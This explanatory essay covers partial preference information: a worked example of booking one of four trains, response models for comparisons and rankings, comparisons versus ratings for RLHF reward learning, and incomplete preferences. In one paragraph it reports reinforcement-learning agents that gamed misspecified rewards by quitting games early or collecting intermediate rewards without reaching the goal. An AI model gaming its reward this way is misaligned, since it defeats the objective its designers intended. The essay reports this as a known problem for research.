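# Partial preference information: what people can tell a machine about what they want, how to ask for it, and how to learn from it

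## Partial preference information and the question it raises

Partial preference information is anything a person conveys that rules out some, but not all, of the preferences she might have. Examples include saying "I'd rather take the 9:40 than the 8:15", saying "too expensive", and choosing a slow train without comment. None of these settles what the person wants in general. Machines that act on people's behalf, such as shopping sites, household robots and chatbots, mostly have to work from this sort of information. Most AI companies try to keep their language models safe by training them further on human preferences, according to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, usually treats preferences as a stand-in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach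 and its technical and philosophical difficulties.

### Four train journeys

A traveller wants a machine to book one of four train journeys. Each journey has a score from 0 to 1 on cheapness, speed and comfort, and higher is better on all three.

| Journey | Cheapness | Speed | Comfort | Utility for this traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
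| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.52 |

The journeys are the options, the things a person can prefer or reject. The traveller prefers C to A, A to B, and B to D, and this ordering is her preference relation. In *Preference Handling*, a tutorial for computer scientists, Brafman and Domshlak require such a relation to be transitive, so anyone who prefers C to A and A to B also prefers C to B. People sometimes leave a pair of options unordered, but this traveller orders every pair.

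A utility function represents the ordering with numbers, with higher numbers for options she likes more. As long as every journey turns out as advertised, any numbers in the right order will do. When there is risk (say the cheap train runs an hour late one day in five), the gaps between the numbers matter too, because she has to weigh a small sure loss against a chance of a big one.

The utility function in the table is linear: it multiplies each score by a weight for how much that feature counts, then adds the results. Her weight vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for cheapness, speed and comfort, so journey A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59. These three weights are enough to order any number of journeys, including ones that are not on the timetable yet. But a linear function assumes preferential independence, which means, for example, that whether she prefers more comfort to less does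 not depend on how fast the train is. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who prefers Toyotas among cheap cars and BMWs among expensive ones, and no sum of a price score and a brand score can reproduce that. A traveller who cares about comfort only on slow trains also violates the assumption.

The machine is not given her weights, so it starts by assigning equal probability to every vector of non-negative weights that add up to one. These vectors form a triangle. At one corner only cheapness counts, at another only speed, at the third only comfort, and at the centre all three count equally. Her weights are a point inside the triangle, somewhat towards the cheapness corner. Each of the four journeys is the best choice in some part of the triangle: C in 44 percent of its area, B and D in about 20 percent each, and A in 16 percent.

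She now signals to the machine that going from 0 to 1 on cheapness would be worth more to her than going from 0 to 1 on speed. Her weight on cheapness must then exceed her weight on speed. The line where the two weights are equal cuts the triangle in half, and the machine discards the half where speed has the larger weight. The remaining half is the consistent set, which contains all the weight vectors that agree with every signal so far. Although her signal mentioned no journey, it rules out D, which beats C only where speed counts more than twice as much as cheapness. It also nearly rules out B, which is best in only 2 percent of the remaining area, compared with 32 percent for A and 66 percent for C.

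Other signals narrow down the possible preferences in the same way. When a shopper prefers one camera to another, Brafman and Domshlak turn her choice into an inequality that the unknown weights must satisfy. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) applies the idea to statements of the form "this is better than that, other things being equal", and uses them to infer preferences the person never stated and to rule out options that cannot be her best.

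Given a consistent set, the machine still has to decide what to book. It could book the journey that is best in the largest part of the set, or it could average each journey's utility over the set and book the one with the highest average. Here both rules pick C. They also picked C before she had given any signal, when the averages were 0.70 for C, 0.63 for D, 0.60 for B and 0.50 for A. Booking C then would have been right only by luck. A traveller who cared only about price would lose 0.3 in utility by taking C instead of A, so the machine had a reason to ask.

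The two rules can also select different options. In an example adapted from Brafman and Domshlak, there are ten options and nine equally likely orderings, each with a different option first and the same option second. The option that is always second has no chance of being the best, but it still seems like the one to pick.

So far we have assumed that the traveller's answers always match her preferences. A response model is an assumption about how a person's preferences lead to the signals she gives, including her errors. In the simplest model, she always chooses the option with the higher utility. Another model allows mistakes and makes them more likely when the utilities are close. A and B differ by only 0.02, so she might well pick B when tired, but it would be surprising if she picked D over C, which differ by 0.14. Under this second kind of model, a signal moves probability from one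 side of the line to the other but doesn't rule anything out. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli treats many kinds of human input this way, as roughly rational choices from a set of options that may never be stated.

Some errors, however, are systematic rather than random. AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the reasons human judges may introduce systematic error into training. Using a response model that treats such errors as noise will lead to high confidence in the wrong weights.

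That leaves the protocol, which sets who speaks when, what the machine may ask, what the person may answer and when the exchange ends. "Show her two journeys, let her pick one, stop after five rounds" is a protocol. Dasgupta describes a more general one in *Towards a theory of interactive learning*. The machine selects one candidate from a set and shows the person a piece of it, small enough to check quickly. She accepts the piece or corrects part of it. The machine removes every candidate that conflicts with the correction, and the next round begins. In one of his examples, the machine shows how it would group six animals, and the expert can reply that the dolphin belongs with the whale.

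### Why nobody hands over complete preferences

The first obstacle is the number of options. Options are usually combinations of features, and ten features with five levels each give almost ten million combinations, each of which would need its own number in a full table. A person can't avoid this problem by naming a goal, because she rarely knows what is available. Brafman and Domshlak point out that she will either ask for something that does not exist or ask for too little and miss something better.

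Obtaining exact utilities takes a lot of effort even with four options. The textbook method, which dates from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s, gives the best option a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and then asks about gambles. At what probability p would the traveller be indifferent between journey A for certain and a gamble that gives her C with probability p and D otherwise? If she knew her preferences perfectly, she would answer 0.5. For journey B she would answer about 0.36, and it is hard to imagine anyone coming up with that number on the spot. Brafman and Domshlak do not expect lay users to manage it without a lot of help. Shoppers on a website will put up with very little effort, but Brafman and Domshlak expect more patience from someone configuring a system she depends on, and still more from an organisation that has hired a decision analyst.

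A programmer could write the utility function on the person's behalf. This is normal in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error and the function is called a reward function. Reward functions written this way go wrong often enough that researchers have published a body of work on the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards and agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal.

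One problem with asking the traveller for her three weights is that a weight has no meaning apart from the range it covers. Price should count for little if fares on the route run from 20 to 25 euros, and for a lot if they run from 20 to 200. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people's weights did not respond to the range when they rated importance directly. This is why the traveller's signal above was about going from 0 to 1, and not about price "mattering more". Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists twelve important mistakes that people frequently make when they say how much of one thing would compensate them for less of another.

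A second problem is that people may not know how they weigh their own preferences, though the evidence is mixed. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people make a series of choices among hypothetical schools, inferred from the choices how much weight each attribute carried, and then asked them to state those weights. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and inferred weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different choice in 16 to 21 percent of decisions. Measurement noise explains part of the gap between stated and inferred weights, since simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge reached a correlation of only 0.79 in the first study, compared with 0.52 for real participants.

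Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, got a much more positive result. Each participant made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, described by nine attributes. Stated and revealed weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films, which was higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

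The two sets of figures are less comparable than they look, because Cash and Oppenheimer correlated across people for each attribute, while Morris and colleagues correlated across attributes for each person. Still, Morris and colleagues' results contradict the flat claim that people cannot know their own weights. People seem to know roughly what matters to them. Their stated weights are therefore useful, but a machine that treats them as a complete specification can book the wrong train. In the example, A and B are 0.02 apart, so a small error in the weights is enough to reverse their order.

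### Three questions and four tests

A machine therefore has to act on partial information and decide when to ask for more. A common approach, which *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes, is to recommend something early and put further questions only if the person is not satisfied. Whoever designs such a machine faces three questions:

- Which signals do people give naturally?
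- How should the machine ask for them, meaning which queries should it put, in what order, and when should it stop?
- Which efficient algorithms can learn from the answers?

"Efficient" covers both the person's time and the computer's. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* defends a computationally heavy method by arguing that questioning people usually takes far longer than computing. A good answer to one of the three questions can also make another harder to answer. A bare "no" to a proposed journey is about the easiest answer for a person to give, but with four journeys on offer, the machine learns from it only that at least one of the others is better.

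A signal is natural if a person can give it without training, quickly, consistently, and without knowing her whole utility function. Most people would need training to answer the gambles described above, and would probably answer them slowly. Ratings of importance are quick but inconsistent, because people give the same rating when the range changes, even though the rating then means something different. Asking for a full weight vector fails the last condition, because the traveller would already have to know the utility function that the machine is trying to learn. "That one is too slow" has a good chance of meeting all four conditions. Kinds of interaction differ measurably in these respects. In the user study in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, evaluating demanded more mental effort than showing, categorising or sorting, and was less usable.

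Consistency is the hardest test because it requires the same preference across all equivalent questions, not just when a question is repeated word for word. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews studies in which equivalent methods of asking produced systematically different answers, and reports the view that people often construct their preferences as they answer. If so, the triangle may sometimes contain no true point for the machine to find. The model assumes that the traveller has "true weights", which is convenient because it lets us check whether a method works. Where that assumption fails, an answer depends on how the question was asked as well as on the person.

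### Three research traditions

Decision analysts have worked on the problem longest. They interviewed people who faced large decisions and built utility functions from the answers. Computer scientists later adopted the models for shopping sites and personal assistants, where no analyst is present and each question must be useful enough to justify asking it. This newer work is usually called preference elicitation. Interactive learning theory came from the mathematical study of machine learning, and preference elicitation is only one of the problems it covers. It studies how many rounds of interaction a learner needs and what guarantees hold at the end. For instance, in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues study a learner that receives simple explanations along with the correct labels, and prove tight bounds on the number of mistakes it makes.

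Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the programmer's reward function with one learned from people's judgements. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to two groups that independently introduced learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011, and they describe its decisive role in training large language models. The first forms of feedback were comparisons and rankings, but Kaufmann and colleagues now also count learning from corrections, advice, natural language and implicit feedback as RLHF. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) surveyed the ways people can teach machines and found many proposals but little discussion of how they compare.

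## Comparing, ranking and rating whole options

A traveller can judge whole journeys without thinking about weights. In a pairwise comparison, the machine shows her two journeys and she picks the better one. In a best-of-k choice, she picks the best of k, and in a full ranking she puts all k in order. In a graded comparison, she picks the better of two and says how much better it is, either in words ("slightly", "much") or as a sum of money. In a numerical rating, she gives a single journey a score, such as 6 out of 10. Approval or rejection is a rating with only two levels, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a video site. Her bar is the utility a journey must reach for her to approve it.

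The table shows how much of the weight triangle remains after each kind of answer, assuming the traveller's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and she answers without error.

| Kind of signal | Her answer | What the machine must also know | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A over B | nothing | 35% |
| Best-of-k choice | C from A, B and C | nothing | 58% |
| Full ranking | C, A, B, D | nothing | 5% |
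| Graded comparison | A slightly over B | "slightly" means by less than 0.05 | 7% |
| Numerical rating | 6 out of 10 for A | 6 means a utility between 0.55 and 0.65 | 17% |
| Rejection | D is not good enough | her bar is 0.55 | 29% |

The 35 percent comes from comparing A and B feature by feature. A is 0.5 better on cheapness, 0.7 worse on speed and 0.1 worse on comfort, so A has the higher utility when 0.5 times the weight on cheapness exceeds 0.7 times the weight on speed plus 0.1 times the weight on comfort. Since the weights add up to one, this means the weight on cheapness must exceed the weight on speed by more than 1/6. The boundary is parallel to the line where the two weights are equal, but closer to the cheapness corner.

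Choosing C from three journeys amounts to two comparisons, C over A and C over B, but it leaves more of the triangle than "A over B" does because C was the most likely choice. If she had chosen A, only 16 percent would have remained, and if she had chosen B, 26 percent. Weighting each possible answer by its probability, the question about three journeys leaves an average of 43 percent of the triangle, and the question about A and B leaves 55 percent. Asking about all three journeys is therefore better here, even though this particular answer was less informative.

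How much the machine learns from the rejection of D depends on how well it knows the bar. If the bar is 0.55, the machine can discard every weight vector that gives D a utility of 0.55 or more, which leaves 29 percent of the triangle. A bar of 0.65 would leave 48 percent. If the bar might be above 0.9, the machine learns nothing, because no weight vector gives D more than 0.9. The machine also learns nothing from some approvals. C scores at least 0.6 on every feature, so a traveller with a bar of 0.55 would approve it whatever her weights were.

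### Response models for choices and rankings

Real travellers make mistakes, and the usual response model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person picks A over B as

P(A over B) = e^(β·u(A)) / (e^(β·u(A)) + e^(β·u(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is her utility function and β measures how reliably she follows it. At β = 0 she picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows her error rate approaches zero. With β = 20, the traveller picks A over B 60 percent of the time and C over D 94 percent of the time. The formula doesn't cover the answer "about equal", which needs its own model.

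The Plackett–Luce model extends this to k options. The probability that she picks C from a set is e^(β·u(C)) divided by the sum of the same expression over every option in the set. With β = 20 again, she picks C from A, B and C 71 percent of the time, A 17 percent and B 12 percent. For a ranking, the model assumes that she picks the best option, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of the correct ranking C, A, B, D is then 0.68 × 0.52 × 0.73, or about 26 percent. Although she almost never puts D above C, most of her rankings would contain an error, so a machine that treated every ranking as certain would usually discard her true weights.

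Plackett–Luce also mishandles near-duplicates. If the operator adds a second train identical to C, the model raises the probability that she takes a C train from 71 to 83 percent, although nothing about her decision has changed. A designer who uses this model should not put copies of the same option in one question.

To learn from such answers, the machine looks for the utility function under which they were most probable. This is the maximum likelihood method. Take β into the utilities and write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The machine then maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

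log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes how RLHF does this for language models. Each record contains a prompt, two responses, and which of the two the person preferred. The reward function replaces u and assigns a number to any response to any prompt. Training usually adjusts this function in small steps. Each comparison raises the preferred response's reward and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability that the current function assigns to the opposite choice, so choices it already predicts with confidence barely change it. Once the reward function fits the comparisons, further training makes the language model produce responses with high reward.

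With little data, maximum likelihood goes badly wrong. Suppose "A over B" is the only answer so far and β is 20. That answer has a probability of 0.60 under her true weights, 0.12 under equal weights, and 0.99995 at the corner of the triangle where only cheapness counts. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore that she cares only about price. The usual solution is a prior, a starting assumption about which utility functions are plausible, which limits how far the estimate moves until enough answers have come in. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior that penalises large parameters and proves that there is then exactly one best estimate.

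### What comparisons and ratings leave unknown

Adding the same number to the utility of every journey doesn't change how they compare, so the zero point can't be learned from comparisons alone. However many comparisons the traveller answers, the machine can't work out whether she would rather take the best train or stay at home, unless staying at home is one of the options she compares.

They also leave the scale unknown. Under Bradley–Terry, only the product of β and the utility gap matters, so a careful person with small utility gaps can be just as likely to give each answer as a careless person with large ones. The train example avoids the problem by adopting the convention that the weights add up to one and the scores run from 0 to 1. This fixes both the scale and the zero point, which the traveller's answers don't determine.

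Ratings supply the missing zero point, but only relative to a threshold that the person doesn't state. Suppose she approves journeys A, B and C and rejects D. If the machine has her threshold, say 0.55, about 7 percent of the triangle remains. Without the threshold, it can infer only that A, B and C each beat D, not how they rank against each other, and 25 percent remains. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine such thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring scores, and two people can put all nine in different places, so they may value a journey equally but score it 7 and 5.

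Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a kind of comparison. In their model, SCoRa, a person who rates an option compares it with an imaginary option that exactly meets her standard. The model estimates the imaginary option's utility along with its other parameters. It also covers graded answers. An answer r, which runs from strongly negative to strongly positive, has a probability proportional to f(r)·e^(r·gap). The gap is the difference in utility between the two options being compared, one of which may be the imaginary one, and f describes how the person's answers would be spread if the gap were zero. If only two answers are possible and f gives them equal weight, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

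Fageot and colleagues prove two desirable properties of such a method. First, changing an answer in favour of an option never lowers that option's estimated lead over the one it was compared with. Second, if the answer scale is bounded, adding, deleting or altering an answer moves the estimated scores by at most a fixed amount, so a few bad answers can do only limited damage.

Combining ratings with comparisons still does not determine the scale of the utilities. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that multiplying all the utilities and the bar by any positive number, and dividing the evaluators' precision by the same number, leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Somebody therefore has to fix one of these quantities by hand.

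### Asking for more in one question

A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways. If the person also marks where the acceptable options end, there are 120 possible answers, which can yield up to 6.9 bits. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this advantage remains in practice.

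Their machine has to learn which words have a positive meaning. It represents each word by 300 numbers that an earlier program had computed from large amounts of text, and it searches for weights that put positive words above a threshold and negative ones below it. Mathematically this is close to the traveller's linear utility with a bar. The machine used one of three kinds of question:

- label one word as positive or negative;
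- pick the most positive (or the most negative) of four words, and label it;
- rank four words and mark the last positive one.

It processed the picks and rankings with the Plackett–Luce formula, and it chose the words for each question to learn as much as possible. To reach 75 percent accuracy, it needed about 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. With randomly chosen words, reaching that accuracy took 315 rankings. In a second test, on whether landscape photographs are beautiful, labels alone did not reach 65 percent accuracy within 2,000 questions, while picks and rankings each reached it in fewer than 1,000.

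Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated the annotators who answered those questions by drawing scores at random from the spread of scores that people had given each word in earlier surveys. They used live participants to measure how long the questions take. Picking from k words took about 4.01 + 0.63k seconds, and ranking k words took about −0.32 + 4.41k seconds. For four words, that is 6.5 seconds for a pick and 17.3 seconds for a ranking. They put a single label at 4.4 seconds.

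Rankings need 85 percent fewer questions than labels, but only about 42 percent less time, because each question takes longer to answer. Multiplying the number of questions by the time per question shows that reaching 75 percent accuracy would take about 95 minutes with labels, 55 with rankings of four words and 51 with picks from four words. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then had the machine maximise information per second, which led it to use rankings of ten words. They report that this cut learning time by more than 57 percent compared with labels, but they had only timed sets of two to eight words, so the time needed to rank ten is an extrapolation.

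The simulation also assumes that someone who ranks four words judges each one as carefully as someone who labels a single word. The timing study gives some reason to doubt this. Of its 101 participants, 83 got every check question with an obvious answer right when picking, but only 63 did when ranking. A designer could reasonably conclude that picking the best of a few options is a safe improvement on yes-or-no questions. The case for long rankings is much weaker until someone repeats the learning experiment with real people.

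### The case for comparisons, and the reply

Most published findings favour comparisons over ratings, according to Fageot and colleagues, who know of only one paper that argues the opposite (Wang and Shah, 2019). Ratings are often criticised for saturating. If a passenger gives 10 out of 10 to every decent train, her ratings can't separate the best from the good, and the best are usually what a recommender system needs to find. People's scales also drift and inflate. Comparisons don't depend on a scale, and they may make people think harder. Fageot and colleagues note that it takes no effort to rate a denialist's video about climate change as harmful and an expert's as reliable, but choosing between two good explainers takes thought and gives a more useful answer.

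They concede that comparisons take more effort than ratings. The person has to keep two items in mind, which is tiring with long texts or videos, while a rating often takes one click. Most applications therefore collect ratings by default and have far more ratings than comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons, though easy to collect, are the wrong data for training a language model. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better-worded answers on two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. Comparisons record one win for A and two for B. They prove that no training algorithm that receives only such comparisons can always find the best available model, however many it receives. This is because two developers can agree on every comparison but disagree about which model is best if they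 care about the prompts to different degrees.

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that this frequency doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100 percent, so the model estimates that the two improvements are equally large. In any case, most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so there is no frequency to observe.

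They also show that ordinary training makes trade-offs of this kind. They followed 100 held-out examples through a training run with direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward function. The average improved, but 27 percent of the examples ended up worse than they started, and the data contained no information about which ones it was acceptable to make worse.

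The theorem is correct, but it applies only when each comparison stays within one prompt, so it doesn't show that comparisons in general are insufficient. If the traveller is going to a job interview and compares trains for the way there and, separately, trains for the way home, her answers show which train she prefers in each direction. They don't show how much more the outward trip matters, so the machine can't determine which upgrade to buy if she can afford only one. A single comparison between the two upgrades would provide the answer. The four-journey example avoids this problem because every comparison already weighs price against speed and comfort.

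Whitfill and Slocum instead propose using money to measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. They showed people two responses to the same prompt and asked how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to get the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 answers in total, and said that this took 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking the better response. Their method then fits a reward function to these amounts, so an improvement worth five dollars counts five times as much as one worth a dollar.

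For pairs not used in training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. This shows that the amounts contain information and not just noise. It's less clear that they measure importance, because the test favors the model that was trained on the kind of answer being predicted, and because no money changed hands. Still, Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on outside benchmarks, and asking for amounts adds only a few seconds per question. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites an earlier robotics study by Wilde and colleagues in which graded comparisons also outperformed plain ones.

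### Learning from ratings alone

Kharyal and colleagues defend ratings on different grounds. Someone who compares two failed attempts by a robot can say which was less bad, but not that both were bad. Ratings can express this, and each one requires watching one behaviour instead of two.

Their method for learning from ratings, called R4, makes no use of a known bar. An earlier method had fixed boundaries between the rating classes and pulled the predicted reward of every behaviour in a class towards the middle of that class. R4 takes one behaviour from each class, adds up the reward that the current reward function gives to each, and ranks them by the totals. It then penalises the squared difference between each behaviour's rank and its rating. Suppose three behaviours have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward function ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The penalty is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67,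 and training adjusts the reward function to reduce it. (The method uses a smoothed version of ranking, since an ordinary ranking jumps from one whole number to the next and gives training no direction to move in.)

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if people rate without error and the machine can represent the true reward function, R4's penalty is lowest for exactly those reward functions that order every pair of differently rated behaviours as the person did. R4 therefore finds the consistent set. It treats ratings as a large batch of comparisons, so uncertainty about where the bars are doesn't affect it, but the learned reward function doesn't record whether a behaviour was good enough, which was supposed to be the advantage of ratings.

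In simulations on six robot-control tasks, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the earlier rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three tasks and reached a higher final performance on four. Each method received the same number of answers, which gave the comparison methods an advantage because a comparison covers two behaviours and a rating only one.

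Eight people then rated 100 recorded behaviours for each task they worked on, and could choose how many rating classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, which shows how much rating scales can vary from person to person. R4 beat the earlier rating method with these ratings too. The participants put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so rating was easy for them. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so we can't tell from it whether comparing would have been harder.

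### Using both

Goldberger and Rudi ask how to split a limited budget between thumbs-up-or-down ratings and comparisons when picking the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants. They simulated pools of 10 to 160 items, with 1,000 runs for each of 24 set-ups. Ratings were correct 75 percent of the time and comparisons 85 percent. A comparison used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating, and the whole budget was enough for four ratings per item.

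The method chooses each question based on the answers so far. It spent most of the first half of the budget on ratings, spread widely over the pool, and then moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off. Using only ratings led to between 1.34 and 15.9 times as much regret as this mixture. Using only comparisons was about as good as the mixture when a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating. Raising this to three times as much increased regret by 57 to 167 percent with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 percent with the mixture. A much simpler rule, which spends the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons, did worse than the full method in 22 of the 24 set-ups, but never by more than 29 percent.

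Fageot and colleagues similarly find in their own simulations that mixing the two kinds of question works better than using either alone when the order of the top items matters most and the machine concentrates its comparisons on them. Neither paper tested this with people, and the result depends on the accuracy and effort assumed for each kind of question. If people in some setting compare no more accurately than they rate, there is little reason to ask for comparisons.

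Regret hardly changed when Goldberger and Rudi gave half of the simulated evaluators a strict private bar for approval and half a lenient one. When all the evaluators were more lenient than the method assumed, regret rose by 27 percent in a pool of 80 and by about 22 percent in a pool of 160, presumably because lenient evaluators approve most of the pool and so do little to separate the top options.

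They also describe a mistake in an early version of their method, which collected too many ratings. Ratings, unlike comparisons, contain information about the average quality of the pool, and the method treated that information as useful. But the average is irrelevant to someone who has to pick a fixed number of items. It matters when picking nothing is allowed. Comparisons are enough for a traveller who must take one of the four trains, but if she might cancel the trip, the machine also has to learn how good a train must be for her to take it.

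## Ties, hesitation and preferences that are incomplete

When the machine shows the traveller journeys A and B, she may pick neither. Many methods leave no room for this. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures the preferences of language models, has the model answer only "A" or "B", varies the order of the options and records how often it picks each. Indecision then shows up only as inconsistent answers, which could have several causes. A missing answer from a person could mean at least four things:

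- She is indifferent, and either train would suit her equally well.
- She hasn't worked it out yet.
- She has a preference but would rather not say.
- She has no preference, because she can't compare the two.

If she is indifferent, the machine learns something about her weights and can book either train. If she hasn't worked out her preference, the machine should give her time or information. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes. A punctuality record may help a traveller who doesn't know how often the cheap train runs late, but it won't help one who can't weigh an hour against twenty euros.

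A refusal to answer can depend on the preference itself. If people who are short of money skip questions about fares, a machine that learns only from completed answers will underestimate how much they care about price. A separate "rather not say" button at least records refusals separately from ties.

### The small-improvement test

One way to test for indifference is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this the small-improvement argument. Let X be journey B, let Y be journey A, and let the improvement be a better seat that raises B's comfort from 0.5 to 0.8. The argument has three premises:

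1. Neither X nor Y is better than the other.
2. X with the improvement is better than X without it.
3. X with the improvement is still not better than Y.

If X and Y had been exactly equal, anything better than X would also have been better than Y. So they weren't equal, and by the first premise neither was better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz's example is about value, but Leonard Savage had hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

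However, the premises are about what is true, and the machine has only her answers. Even the traveller from the earlier sections, whose weights are exact and whose preferences are complete, could give all three answers if she couldn't detect small differences. Suppose she reports a tie whenever two utilities differ by less than 0.05. A and B differ by 0.02, so she calls them about equal. The better seat raises B by 0.06, from 0.57 to 0.63, so she notices the improvement. But 0.63 is only 0.04 above A, so she calls those two about equal as well.

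Some philosophers explain hard cases generally as ignorance of this sort. Others, including John Broome, attribute them to vagueness. "At least as good as" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that X is better. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but his argument relies on a principle about comparatives, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to that principle.

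Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, replies that the hard cases reveal a fourth relation, parity, and are not borderline applications of a vague word. Two things are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. Her main illustration compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor, so if one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, he is comparable to Michelangelo too.

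A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. If the answers are accurate, the test shows that the two options weren't exactly equal, but it can't show which of the other explanations is right. It matters more whether time or information would change the person's answer. Either can help if she doesn't yet know enough to choose, but if the cause is vagueness, parity or incomparability, asking again probably just annoys her.

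### Utility without completeness

Expected utility theory normally assumes completeness, meaning that a person prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without this assumption. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms because, besides describing people inaccurately, as other axioms do, it is hard to accept as a standard they should meet. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as originally stated and showed that it holds under stronger conditions, such as when a finite number of linear functions define the preference.

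No single utility function can represent an incomplete preference exactly, because it gives A and B a number each, and any two numbers can be compared. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that a set of utility functions can represent any preference over gambles that satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness, given a technical condition on the prizes that any finite list of trains meets. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility. If some functions give one gamble more expected utility and others give it less, the person's preference leaves the two unranked. Dubra and colleagues also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.

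A second traveller has no settled view of how price trades off against speed. All the weight vectors between (0.55, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) together represent her preferences. A beats B by 0.08 at the first end and B beats A by 0.10 at the other, so she can't rank them. Her weight on comfort is the same throughout, so the better seat always adds 0.06 to B's score. A still leads by 0.02 at the first end, so she still can't rank the two. She therefore gives the same three answers as the first traveller, but for a different reason.

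The second traveller's set has nearly the same mathematics as the consistent set from earlier, but it describes her preferences as they are, while the consistent set describes what the machine hasn't learned and shrinks with good questions. If the machine keeps asking her questions until one weight vector remains, it will either never finish or push her into inventing an answer.

Picking one function from the set and maximising it isn't safe either. Suppose a traveller strictly prefers the faster of two trains with the same fare, but her set includes a function that depends only on price. That function gives both trains the same value, so a machine maximising it might book the slower one. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, characterises the preferences that can be represented by a compact set of functions, each of which preserves strict preferences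 as well as indifferences.

The representation also implies an answer to a puzzle by Caspar Hare, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a train version, a coin toss decides where each of two tickets takes the second traveller. The first ticket gives her A on heads and B on tails, with a free coffee either way. The second gives her B on heads and A on tails, without coffee. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't say that the first ticket turned out better, because she is comparing A with B. But the first ticket has a higher expected utility under every function in her set, by exactly the value of the coffee. Hare also argues for taking the improved gamble, which here is the first ticket.

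### Preferences inside a mental model

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, uses "partial preference" in a different sense, to mean a preference that exists within a person's mental model of a situation, such as "that was embarrassing" or "this painting is better than that one". He proposes eliciting these preferences with one-step hypotheticals, brief descriptions of an imagined situation that make a person picture it and reach a preference. "Would you rather stand for an hour or pay ten euros more?" would probably qualify.

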